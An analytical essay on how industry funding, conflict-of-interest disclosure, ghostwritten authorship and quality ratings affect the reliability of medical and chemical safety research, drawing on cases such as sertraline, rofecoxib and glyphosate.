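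This reasoning depends heavily on assuming that so few treatments work, which seems too pessimistic for drugs that have already passed earlier trials. If half of the drugs work, a better study will detect more real benefits and can easily produce more favourable results. The model also gives sponsored and unsponsored treatments the same chance of working, which rules out the possibility that companies test better drugs. It provides good reason to reject a flat discount, but weaker reason to think that bias explains the gap.

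Data from real trials leave both explanations open. Hughes and colleagues compared 1,533 randomised trials from three leading medical journals and found that the main result was positive in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 54% of the others. The industry-funded trials were also more often double blind, and the researchers conclude that readers should judge a trial by its rigour rather than its funder. They suggest that companies may concentrate on drugs that did well in earlier trials, but may also test drugs against a placebo instead of an established treatment, or leave negative results unpublished. The researchers took most of their information on design from abstracts and had no data on unpublished trials, so they could not say how much each factor contributed.

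*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews from 1998 to 2023. In observational studies, where researchers analyse what happened without assigning treatments, the odds of a significant result in the sponsor's favour were 22.4 times as high with industry funding. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. Observational researchers usually have more choices about whom to compare and how, which gives a sponsor's interest more room to influence the result. But the two kinds of study also examine different products, so the comparison does not prove that these choices caused the difference.

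### How disclosure affects the people who disclose

Helping readers decide how much to discount a study's findings is only one reason journals ask for disclosure. In *How do disclosure policies fail?*, De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2009) identify the main goals of these policies as preventing bias, helping people identify it, and avoiding the appearance of it. They argue that the policies do little to achieve any of these goals and that better alternatives exist.

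The best-known evidence on prevention comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more the closer they came. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they received suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did.

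Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advisers' suggestions more, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 when the conflict was secret. Disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, give two possible reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate. Advisers may feel freer to do so once the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing, or they may do it on purpose because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied both mechanisms in further experiments.

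In other experiments, Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised later learned the true values. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when people could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. The advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. In the coin experiment the range was wide, so an adviser who suggested a high figure might have believed it.

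Cain is defending his own experiments here, but sponsored research does look more like the wide range. Tyl could give reasons for using her strain of rat, and no later event exposed the choice as a lie. However, a student who advises a stranger once differs from a scientist whose colleagues may try to repeat the work. The experiments show that disclosure can increase bias, but they didn't test whether having to declare their funding makes researchers exaggerate more in their papers.

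Laws on payments to doctors offer some evidence of disclosure's effects outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study in which a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. After a federal law required drug companies to report their payments, average payments hardly changed, and the companies paid fewer doctors more each. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more, so disclosure seems to have discouraged the people with the least at stake.

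### What readers do with a disclosure

A funding statement gives readers a reason to look for bias, but they can't identify it without knowing what went wrong. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who said that it is difficult for anyone but a highly specialised expert to recognise a biased opinion. With only a disclosure to go on, other readers have to guess at the author's motives.

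Doctors sometimes react strongly to a funder's name. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to assess abstracts they had written about trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of the trials, including the blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. Each abstract named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder, chosen at random.

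In a study reported by NEJM Clinician, doctors who read trial abstracts recognised the better trials and trusted them more. But they discounted both rigorous and weak trials when the abstract named a drug company as the funder. They rated the same methods as less rigorous, and they were only half as willing to prescribe the drug as when the abstract named the NIH.

The doctors were wrong about the methods described in the abstracts, which were identical. They may still have been right to trust the results less, since an abstract leaves out much that a sponsor could have influenced. A similar discount at every level of quality is harder to defend, because good blinding and a large sample rule out some of the ways a sponsor could have biased the trial. The experiment may also exaggerate how much disclosures normally affect doctors' reading. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012)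 mentions that the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures.

Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), hospital clinicians read a description of an invented antidepressant study. Those who read that the lead investigator had several conflicts of interest rated its credibility 31% lower. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that naming the funder or the conflict had a large effect on their confidence. The Dutch psychiatrists in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* were critical of the industry, but they judged a trial of an invented drug equally credible whether or not they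 saw that a company had funded it. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives found the trial more credible.

The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) followed 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, choosing at random which reviewers would see the authors' full conflict statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the statements gave the manuscripts an average of 2.74, and those who didn't gave them 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Chance could explain either difference. These reviewers had the whole manuscript and more expertise than most readers. Perhaps they judged the work on its merits, as Borgert would want, but the trial gives no sign that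 disclosure helped them find faults they would otherwise have missed.

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes two ways this happens. A patient whose doctor discloses a conflict of interest may trust the advice less but follow it anyway, because refusing would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker report that this pressure weakens when people can decline the advice away from the adviser, so it probably matters little to someone reading a journal alone. The second effect could easily occur in print, where a reader may take a paid consultancy as a sign that the author is a leading expert and trust the paper more.

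### Disclosure and trust

Disclosure does not prevent the appearance of bias either, since a funding statement draws attention to the conflict. Barrios and colleagues measured how much a conflict of interest reduces trust. They asked economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults to read short descriptions of nine findings and rate how much they believed them. The respondents then learned of a conflict, chosen at random from several versions, and rated how it changed their trust. In nearly every case, the description made clear that the author had disclosed the conflict.

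Trust fell by 28% on average. The researchers also estimated that a paper with a conflict could change a reader's mind 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without one. This figure is higher because readers already suspect some conflicts before they hear of any. Both numbers depend on how the researchers turned words into percentages. For example, they counted "somewhat" reduced trust as a fall of 20%.

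The differences between kinds of conflict are more informative than the averages. Trust depended far more on a company's control over the research than on the size of its fee. When an author had received a consulting fee from an interested company, trust fell by 37% if the fee was $10,000 and by 44% if it was $1 million. When a company supplied private data, trust fell by 52% if it kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% if it gave up that right. The respondents seem right to care about this, because a right of review lets a company directly influence what the paper reports. Yet a typical funding statement names the payer and may leave out the terms of the funding.

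Only 2% of the economists believed that academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately. Barrios and colleagues point out that this suspicion also harms independent researchers, because readers cannot reliably tell them apart from researchers with undisclosed ties.

If sponsored results are less reliable, readers should trust them less, and a policy that made those results look unbiased would mislead them. De Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that disclosure does little to avoid the appearance of bias, but avoiding that appearance may be the wrong goal.

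### The best case for disclosure

The strongest defence is that funding disclosure lets others check a study, an argument Hopewell and colleagues make for openness in general. They describe the disclosure of conflicts as context for judging a trial's rigour and risk of bias. A reader who sees that the manufacturer paid for a trial can check whether the comparison treatment was fair, which patients the researchers excluded, and whether they reported every outcome. In the drug example, these checks would move a reader from 80% towards 67% or 94%.

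Disclosure also helps people who study research as a whole. Hughes and colleagues could compare industry-funded trials with others only because the papers named their funders. Without disclosure, nobody could have measured how often sponsored studies favour their sponsors, and readers would have no basis for discounting sponsored results. This benefit does not depend on whether individual doctors react sensibly to a company's name.

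Most of the experimental evidence does not refute these arguments, because they depend on somebody carrying out the checks rather than on disclosure making authors more honest or readers more perceptive. According to *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, most authors who discuss disclosing non-financial conflicts consider it necessary but insufficient, and a small minority think it may even be inappropriate. For financial conflicts, the evidence supports the majority's position. Publishing the funder's name takes little effort and makes other inquiries possible, but it does not replace them.

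### When the funder should raise more suspicion

Industry pays for more than half of research and development in countries like the United States, so readers cannot treat all of it with equal suspicion. Elliott proposes that they should be most wary when the findings are ambiguous or need a good deal of interpretation, and a person or organisation has both a strong incentive and the opportunity to distort them.

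Much commercial research does not meet these conditions. A company that develops a battery has a strong incentive to get the science right, because customers will notice if the battery fails. Its incentive is different when it studies whether a chemical in the battery slightly raises the risk of cancer. Customers are unlikely ever to trace an illness to the product, so a mistaken finding of safety could be profitable for years.

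In chemical safety testing, researchers usually cannot expose people to harmful doses, so they have to draw conclusions from animals, cells and surveys, which leave room for disagreement. Manufacturers may have spent tens of millions of dollars on a pesticide before they submit it for approval. They can also influence the tests, because even under official guidelines, researchers can often choose the strain of animal, and sometimes the doses and the statistical analysis. Hiring an outside laboratory takes these choices away from the manufacturer's managers, but the laboratory has its own reason to please the client because it depends on repeat business.

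The conditions also apply to funders outside industry. Elliott gives the example of the US Department of Energy paying for research on whether its own facilities dispose of nuclear waste safely. Environmental groups may have an incentive to exaggerate a danger, although they usually have less money to spend on influencing research.

Elliott drew the conditions from notorious cases, such as tobacco and climate change, nearly all of which met them. These cases do not show how often research that meets the conditions is sound, and Elliott accepts that some of it is exemplary. To estimate the risk, someone would have to compare studies that meet the conditions with studies that don't, and check the results against later independent work. Until then, a reader can use the conditions to decide which studies to examine first, but not how much less to trust their findings.

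A funding statement helps establish who had an incentive. To judge whether the findings were ambiguous, a reader has to know the field or ask someone who does. The reader also has to find out who designed the study, held the data and wrote the paper to judge whether there was an opportunity to act on that incentive.

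## What the list of authors tells a reader

A reader who wants to know who designed a study, held its data and wrote it up will naturally look at the list of authors and the notes on contributions at the end of the paper. The ICMJE's rules cover both.

### Who counts as an author

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author has to meet them all. Authors must have:

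- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important content;
- approved the final version;
- agreed to be accountable for the accuracy and integrity of the whole.

The editors added the last criterion in 2013, partly because of concern about ghostwriters, who write papers that other people sign, and guest authors, who sign papers they contributed little to.

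People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements, with a description of what they did. ICMJE gives writing assistance as an example of work that does not by itself make someone an author. A paper can therefore properly list as an author a professor who helped interpret the data and commented on the draft, and name only in the acknowledgements the professional who wrote every word from other people's analysis.

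A company statistician, by contrast, meets the first criterion by analysing the data. ICMJE wants everyone who meets it to have the chance to review and approve the paper. A company breaks this rule if it never shows its statistician the draft and then leaves the statistician off the author list for that reason.

A list of names does not show what each person did, so ICMJE strongly encourages journals to publish contribution statements as well. It concedes that these statements do not settle how much a person must contribute, and how well, to count as an author. The authors, not the editors, decide together who qualifies. If they cannot agree, ICMJE refers the dispute to the institution where they did the work.

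### How a publication plan works

These rules suit researchers who carry out a study and write it up themselves. Drug companies often organise the work differently. In *Publication Planning 101*, Sismondo and Nicholson (2009) describe how publication planners turn a company's data into journal articles and conference talks. Their account rests mostly on the 2007 meeting of the planners' professional society, which Sismondo, a philosopher, attended.

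A planning team may form two years before a drug's expected launch, or when the last large trials begin. One planner advised starting "before too much data has gone unpublished". The team studies what competitors have published and chooses key messages for particular audiences. A seminar leader at the meeting preferred the term "communication points", because critics associate "messages" with marketing.

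The team then matches each planned article to a journal by readership, rejection rate and publication time. It also times the submissions so that the number of articles peaks around the launch. A contract research organisation usually runs the trial, company statisticians analyse the data, and medical writers draft the articles.

Academic authors tend to join late. *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House*, a book chapter by Sismondo, draws on planners' meetings held between 2007 and 2017. In a flowchart from one large drug company, choosing the authors is the fourth step, after staff have discussed the data, made "tactical plans" and picked the journal. Planners look for "key opinion leaders", well-known specialists who can influence other doctors. One speaker estimated that half of companies show authors only the next-to-last draft. Another advised planners to make authors contribute something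 by asking them narrow questions, such as whether the writer had picked up the right point.

The planners were talking to one another about how to do their job well, so their remarks are good evidence of what they consider normal. The remarks are weaker evidence of how common each step is, because they contain speakers' estimates rather than survey results.

### Ghost management

In *Ghost Management*, Sismondo (2007) uses the title term for cases in which companies and their agents control or shape several steps in a paper's research, analysis, writing and publication, largely out of readers' sight. Ghostwriting concerns only the writing, and Sismondo does not consider it a scientific problem in itself. An independent research group may hire a writer to improve its English, and a company may steer a paper even when a professor wrote it without help.

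Naming the writer ends ghostwriting, but the company keeps its control. Sismondo observes that many forms of ghost management break only the rule about acknowledging contributors. A company that acknowledges everyone follows that rule too, and it can still choose the comparison drug, decide which analyses become articles, and time their publication.

One of Sismondo's examples is a trial of rofecoxib, the painkiller whose maker, Merck, left deaths out of an analysis for the FDA. The first author of the article reporting the trial told *The New York Times* that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial before asking for help with the paper, and had written the first draft. The article also omitted some participants' deaths. Readers would have learned about Merck's part in the paper from a full list of contributors, but not about the missing deaths.

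Sismondo and Doucet take a more radical position in *Publication Ethics and the Ghost Management of Medical Publication* (2010), arguing that journals should stop publishing commercially sponsored articles because trials run mainly for marketing put patients at risk without justification. But this would also exclude company trials that answer questions important to patients. Their argument also concerns the ethics of experimenting on people, and a trial that wronged its participants can still produce a true result.

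### What one statement leaves open

Suppose a journal publishes a trial in which a new drug from an invented company, Harwell Pharma, lowers blood pressure more than an older drug. The paper ends with this statement:

> A.M. and B.L. helped design the study and interpret the data. C.P., an employee of Harwell Pharma, analysed the data. All authors critically reviewed the manuscript, approved the final version and accept responsibility for the work. The authors thank D.R. of Larch Communications for medical writing support and E.N. of the same firm for editorial coordination. Harwell Pharma paid for both services. All authors had access to the data needed to support the publication.

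A reader learns several useful things from this, but each phrase leaves something open.

| Phrase | What a reader learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "contributed to the design" | Two academics had some part in the design | Whether they proposed the trial or commented on a finished plan |
| "analysed the data" | A company employee did the analysis | Which other analyses the employee ran and left out |
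| "critically reviewed" | The authors read a draft | Whether they saw an early draft, and whether the company could refuse their changes |
| "medical writing support" | The company paid for a writer | Whether the writer corrected the English or wrote the first draft before the academics joined |
| "editorial coordination" | An agency handled the manuscript | Whether the agency also chose the journal and the message |
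| "data needed to support the publication" | The authors could see some data | Who decided what they needed |

The wording about data follows a code that the American drug industry's lobbying group revised in 2009. Sismondo points out that the companies can decide whether "data" means patients' records or finished statistics.

The statement fits two different histories. In one, A.M. proposed the trial, insisted on a full dose of the older drug and rewrote the paper's conclusion. In the other, Harwell chose a low dose of the older drug to make its own look stronger, and A.M. suggested a small change to the plan and answered two questions about the next-to-last draft. The credit is accurate in both cases, but only the first trial compares the drugs fairly.

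Sismondo calls this "quasi-transparency" and gives an example from the drug company GSK. Five university researchers and three GSK employees signed an article, and the acknowledgements thanked eight more people by name, all of whom worked directly or indirectly for the company. Readers could see that GSK's people had done a great deal, but not how much the university researchers had done.

### The sertraline articles

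The most detailed evidence on publication planning comes from a document that the psychiatrist David Healy gained access to through a lawsuit he was involved in. The document, from January 1999, lists 85 manuscripts on Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft) that an agency called Current Medical Directions was coordinating for the company. For some, the authors were still "to be determined". Healy and Dinah Cattell published an analysis of the list in 2003.

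Sismondo compared the 85 manuscripts with the articles on sertraline in the Medline database for 1998 to 2000. He found 211 with sertraline in the title and 479 with it as a keyword, and estimated that Pfizer had managed between 18% and 40% of the literature through this one agency. The upper figure is probably too high, because only 55 of the manuscripts had appeared by early 2001, which would lower the range to between 11% and 26%, and some of those 55 did not have the drug's name in the title. Even so, one agency was involved in at least a tenth of the articles about a widely used drug.

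The 55 published articles included 25 clinical trials, and all 25 favoured Pfizer's drug, sertraline. Healy and Cattell compared the agency's articles with 41 others on sertraline treatment, of which 18 were favourable, 20 unfavourable and 3 ambiguous. The two groups contained different kinds of article, so this contrast does not measure how far the agency tilted the results. Only 6 of the 41 were randomised trials, and most of the 20 unfavourable articles described side effects.

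Comparing an article with its own trial data reveals more. The published article on one of the agency-linked trials did not mention that a patient taking sertraline died by suicide or that three others stopped treatment because of increasing suicidal thoughts.

The agency's articles also reached more readers. They appeared in more prominent journals, and those published in 1998 received an average of 20.2 citations, compared with 7.7 for the other articles, excluding letters. Some of this difference is expected because clinical trials usually attract more citations than reports of side effects.

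The agency's 55 articles had an average of 6.6 authors, more than twice the average for the others, but only 2 acknowledged writing help from someone who was not an author. A reader who took a long author list as a sign that every contributor was named would have wrongly trusted the agency's articles more than the others. Acknowledging the writers would have corrected the credits, but the article would still have omitted the suicide.

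### The glyphosate review

Authorship matters even more in a literature review than in a trial, because much of a review's value lies in the authors' judgement about which studies to believe. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, and its active ingredient, glyphosate. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use. In the acknowledgements, quoted in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), they thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" and named staff who had provided "scientific support".

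Monsanto's internal emails became public in 2017 through lawsuits by people who believed that Roundup had given them cancer. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces a 2015 email in which a Monsanto scientist suggested producing a new paper cheaply by having the company write it, while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The scientist added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes (Undark, 2025) describe other emails in which employees praised one another for their work on the review, including "writing" it.

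Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, to retract the review, and it did so in late 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), most of the concerns in the retraction notice were about Monsanto employees who had apparently helped write the review without being named as authors. The editor, Martin van den Berg, also objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies even though other studies existed. ConsumerAffairs' *Fresh controversy about the active ingredient in Roundup* reports another ground for the retraction, that the authors had not disclosed apparent financial ties to the company.

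Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's part did not amount to authorship and was properly disclosed in the acknowledgements. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its policy against ghostwriting. Borgert, the toxicologist who wants journals to ask for laboratory notebooks instead of funding statements, has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer and organised a protest by more than 60 researchers. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that nobody has shown a scientific flaw in the review, and that later assessments with access to all the data reached similar conclusions.

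They are right that the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers this unlikely, and that dispute depends on many other studies. But readers had taken the review for the judgement of three outside experts. If the 2015 email is accurate, the review was closer to Monsanto's judgement, endorsed by those experts, and gave readers much less reason to change their minds.

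The acknowledgements did not make this clear to everyone. When Undark asked whether a typical reader would understand that Monsanto's staff might have written large parts of the review, Borgert replied that he would expect company employees to have summarized the studies in writing. Someone with long experience of industry research may well read "scientific support" that way, but an ordinary doctor or journalist probably would not.

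Naming a company's employee as an author does not show who wrote the text either. A 2015 review of glyphosate led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim listed a Monsanto scientist among its authors and identified the employer. Krimsky and Gillam found that, in an internal memo that year, the same scientist reported having ghostwritten the paper. The publisher was investigating the review in June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). One of the review's authors stands by its integrity, and Bayer calls the allegations absurd because the review openly named the employee. The memo and the list of authors could both be accurate.

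Statements about authorship can also be false. Krimsky and Gillam describe a set of 2016 glyphosate reviews whose authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. The company's emails show that a Monsanto scientist edited the drafts and indicated which parts should stay and which could be cut. Readers could not discover this until a court case made the emails public.

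### The planners' defence

Publication planners object to the word "ghostwriter". In a 2011 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, their professional society, ISMPP, wrote that medical writers work under the direction of the named authors, who then acknowledge them. The society agrees that it is ghostwriting if the authors have not directed the work or a contributor goes unmentioned, and it opposes the practice. Planners also tend to say the scandals are in the past. Sismondo and his associates attended planners' meetings for a decade and heard more about codes of ethics in the later years, but found that the core of the work had not changed.

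The planners' best argument is that professional help gets results published sooner and reported more fully. Healy and Cattell accepted part of it. They thought agencies probably wrote better than busy clinicians and published some results the clinicians would have left unpublished. A journal editor at the 2007 meeting thanked planners for their manuscripts and said editors could tell when expert writers had helped.

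The evidence Sismondo and Nicholson report from the planners is less convincing. One claimed that journals accepted 78% of its manuscripts on first submission. This suggests the writers know what editors like, but not that they report every outcome. *Increasing the trust in scientific authorship* (2003), a commentary on Healy and Cattell's work, noted that little research had examined how industry-funded writing help affects the medical literature.

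A company that speeds up the publication of some papers can also abandon others. *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House* reports a single anecdote of this, in which a publishing executive tells planners about a company author whose papers needed only minor revisions before a journal could publish them. The author never sent the revisions, and later explained that the company had lost interest in the product. Readers cannot learn about an abandoned paper from a list of authors, though they may find the trial in a public registry.

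### What better accounting can repair

A more accurate list of authors can at least show readers who was responsible for the work. Sismondo cites a study that compared the protocols of industry-initiated trials in Copenhagen with the published articles. It found signs of unnamed authors in 75% of the articles, many of them company statisticians. If the articles had named the statisticians, readers would have known that the company carried out the analysis and whom to ask about it.

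Contribution statements could also be more specific. If Harwell's paper had stated who wrote the first draft, when each academic joined and whether the company could veto changes, readers could have told A.M.'s two possible histories apart. They would still have needed to know enough about blood-pressure drugs to notice an unfairly low dose.

Formal responsibility can also give an honest researcher grounds to refuse. Aubrey Blumsohn, a specialist in bone disease, tested samples from a trial of Procter & Gamble's osteoporosis drug without knowing which patients had taken it. The company hired a writer who knew its "key messages" and made Blumsohn an author of three articles. He thought the results looked odd, but the company would not let him see which samples came from treated patients. After one article had appeared, he refused to sign a journal's declaration that he had had full access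 to the data. The other two articles never came out.

Blumsohn lost his job after speaking publicly about the dispute. When he finally saw the data, he found that the company had cut off the analysis where it showed the drug to be ineffective. The declaration had kept two articles out of print only because an author was willing to lose them rather than sign it.

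## What registration, checklists and quality ratings tell a reader

In 2011 Conrad and Becker combined five existing lists into ten criteria for judging a chemical safety study without counting its funder against it. Elliott groups the criteria by what they assess and places some in two groups.

| Group | What the criteria assess | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | A clear, factual objective and a suitable design; peer review; outside review of the research programme |
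| Preventive | Whether anyone has taken steps against bias | A legal guarantee that the lead investigator controls design, analysis and publication; listing in a public registry beforehand; pay that does not depend on the result |
| Preventive and facilitative | Both whether anyone has taken steps against bias and whether others can check the study | Disclosure of funding and other interests; disclosure of payments to academics for lending their names; a clear line between academic and contract research |
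| Facilitative | Whether others can check the study | Public release of data and methods |

Of the ten criteria, only a suitable design is itself part of what makes a study credible. The other nine are proxies for credibility. Researchers can release all the data from a very poor study, and an investigator with full control can still misread the results.

Conrad and Becker also suggest judging a study's design by proxies. One is compliance with Good Laboratory Practice or similar rules for epidemiology, neither of which covers design quality. Another is approval by an ethics board, which mainly protects participants. Outside experts can help choose a design, but a company can pick experts who share its views.

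A proxy is still useful if it correlates closely enough with credibility. Elliott found very little evidence that any of the ten proxies did. Economists have since studied one of them, registration, in some detail.

Registration can commit researchers to a plan, whereas most documented procedure only describes what they did. Researchers complete a reporting checklist such as CONSORT when they write up a trial, too late to change its design. If a sponsor registers a trial before the first patient enrols, it puts the trial's existence and main outcome on public record. Anyone who checks the registry can then see if the trial's results never appear or its main outcome changes. But a sponsor can also register a badly chosen outcome and follow the plan exactly.

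### What quality ratings miss

People who review all the trials on a question usually assess each one for risk of bias. The best-known tool for this comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Reviewers read a trial's written report and judge how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, how many patients dropped out, and whether any outcomes are missing. They rate the risk of bias from each source as low, high or unclear.

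If sponsors got favourable results through sloppy methods, their studies should score worse on these ratings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 other studies were favourable, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would be. Favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

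The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the standard ratings. The reviewers found no difference in how researchers had randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies had a low risk of bias from blinding 1.25 times as often as the others (1.05 to 1.50). A reader who relied on the ratings would therefore have trusted the sponsored studies slightly more.

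Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard ratings cannot explain. Their figures show that the ratings miss whatever causes the difference, but the cause need not be a fault in the trials. Better drugs, weaker comparisons and unpublished trials, all suggested as explanations by Hughes and colleagues, could leave the ratings unchanged. If a company runs four trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck, the chance of at least one favourable result is about 19%. If the company then publishes only a favourable trial, the published evidence will be misleading even if that trial's methods deserve a perfect rating.

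The review also found that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies (0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain innocently, because a better drug should produce better results but gives researchers no reason to draw conclusions that the results do not support. Only six papers examined this, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether the funder belongs in the rating

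Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, proposed in 2013 that the Cochrane tool include the funding source as a standard item. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes her five reasons. She argued that funding fits the definition of a bias, that there is evidence that it affects results, and that the existing items cannot capture the effect. She added that sources of bias can overlap, so a funding item need not be separate from the rest, and that funding can matter even if companies paid for every trial in a review, as when rival companies each test their own drug.

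In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), the statistician Jonathan Sterne argued that skilled professionals tend to run industry trials, and that there was little evidence of worse methods or more fraud. He attributed the problems mainly to unpublished trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of comparison treatment. If a company hides its negative trials, the published ones may be sound, but a reviewer who combines only those will get a biased result.

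Sterne's main example was VIGOR, a trial that Merck sponsored to compare its painkiller rofecoxib with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks. The published article suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne argued that the warning had been in the published results all along. Reviewers who discounted the trial because Merck paid for it might have given less weight to a correct warning.

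In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the article had left out three heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib. Reviewers could not have discovered this from the article, just as they could not have spotted the mismatched Tamiflu capsules. Both were faults in the trials or their reports, so bias can enter before reviewers combine trials. Bero is therefore right that the ratings can miss serious problems within a trial. However, marking every sponsored trial as high risk would not identify the ones with these problems.

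Sterne wanted reviewers to display conflicts of interest, search especially hard for missing results and examine the comparison treatment. These steps would tell readers more than marking a study down for its funder, if reviewers have the time and access to carry them out. If they don't, a reader who sees only good ratings will be too confident.

Cochrane did not add funding to the next version of its tool. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the new version's five areas: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. The original tool also had a category for "other" biases, where reviewers could consider funding. In *Antibiotics versus no treatment for asymptomatic bacteriuria*, a review of treatment in care homes, the reviewers kept the original tool for this reason.

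Cochrane's handbook now handles conflicts of interest separately. Reviewers consider whether a trial's funding or its researchers' financial ties give grounds for "notable concern". They can take this into account when they assess the trial's methods, look for missing results and interpret differences between trials. Researchers have worked on a tool for this, TACIT (the Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials). Like Sterne, the handbook treats a conflict as a reason to look further, not as a fault in itself.

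### The same drugs under different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates the effect of sponsorship from the quality of the drugs by comparing trials of the same treatments under different funders. The drug company Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

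The data came from two large reviews of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the main analysis covers 509 published trials, all randomised and double blind. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed an author or had other declared ties to one, or if the data came from the company's website.

For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a difference of 2 points. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was therefore 14 points larger in the trials its maker sponsored.

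Oostrom combined such comparisons across all the drugs with this equation:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γX + G + ε

Here y is how much better a drug did than the placebo or, in trials without one, usually the least effective treatment. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and β is the sponsorship effect. X covers the year of publication and the scale psychiatrists used to rate patients, α is a constant, and ε is the remaining variation. G gives each drug its own baseline in each pairing, so the equation compares trials of paroxetine against placebo only with each other.

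Oostrom estimated the effect of sponsorship at 0.17 standard deviations (standard error 0.05), about half the average lead of 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come out best in their trials, on a base of 39%.

The effect was larger when industry funded every trial of a pairing, at 0.25 on a base of 0.30, compared with 0.16 on a base of 0.41 for pairings that included trials without a sponsored drug. One would expect this if rival companies pull the results in opposite directions, and it supports Bero's point about reviews in which companies paid for every trial.

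When Oostrom used only trials published after a drug's approval, the effect was still 0.15. This restriction matters because a drug's early trials, most of which its maker runs, might look unusually good by luck and so help it win approval. The effect fell to 0.10 when larger trials counted for more. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which chance could explain, so the evidence is mainly about antidepressants.

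### Missing trials and trial design

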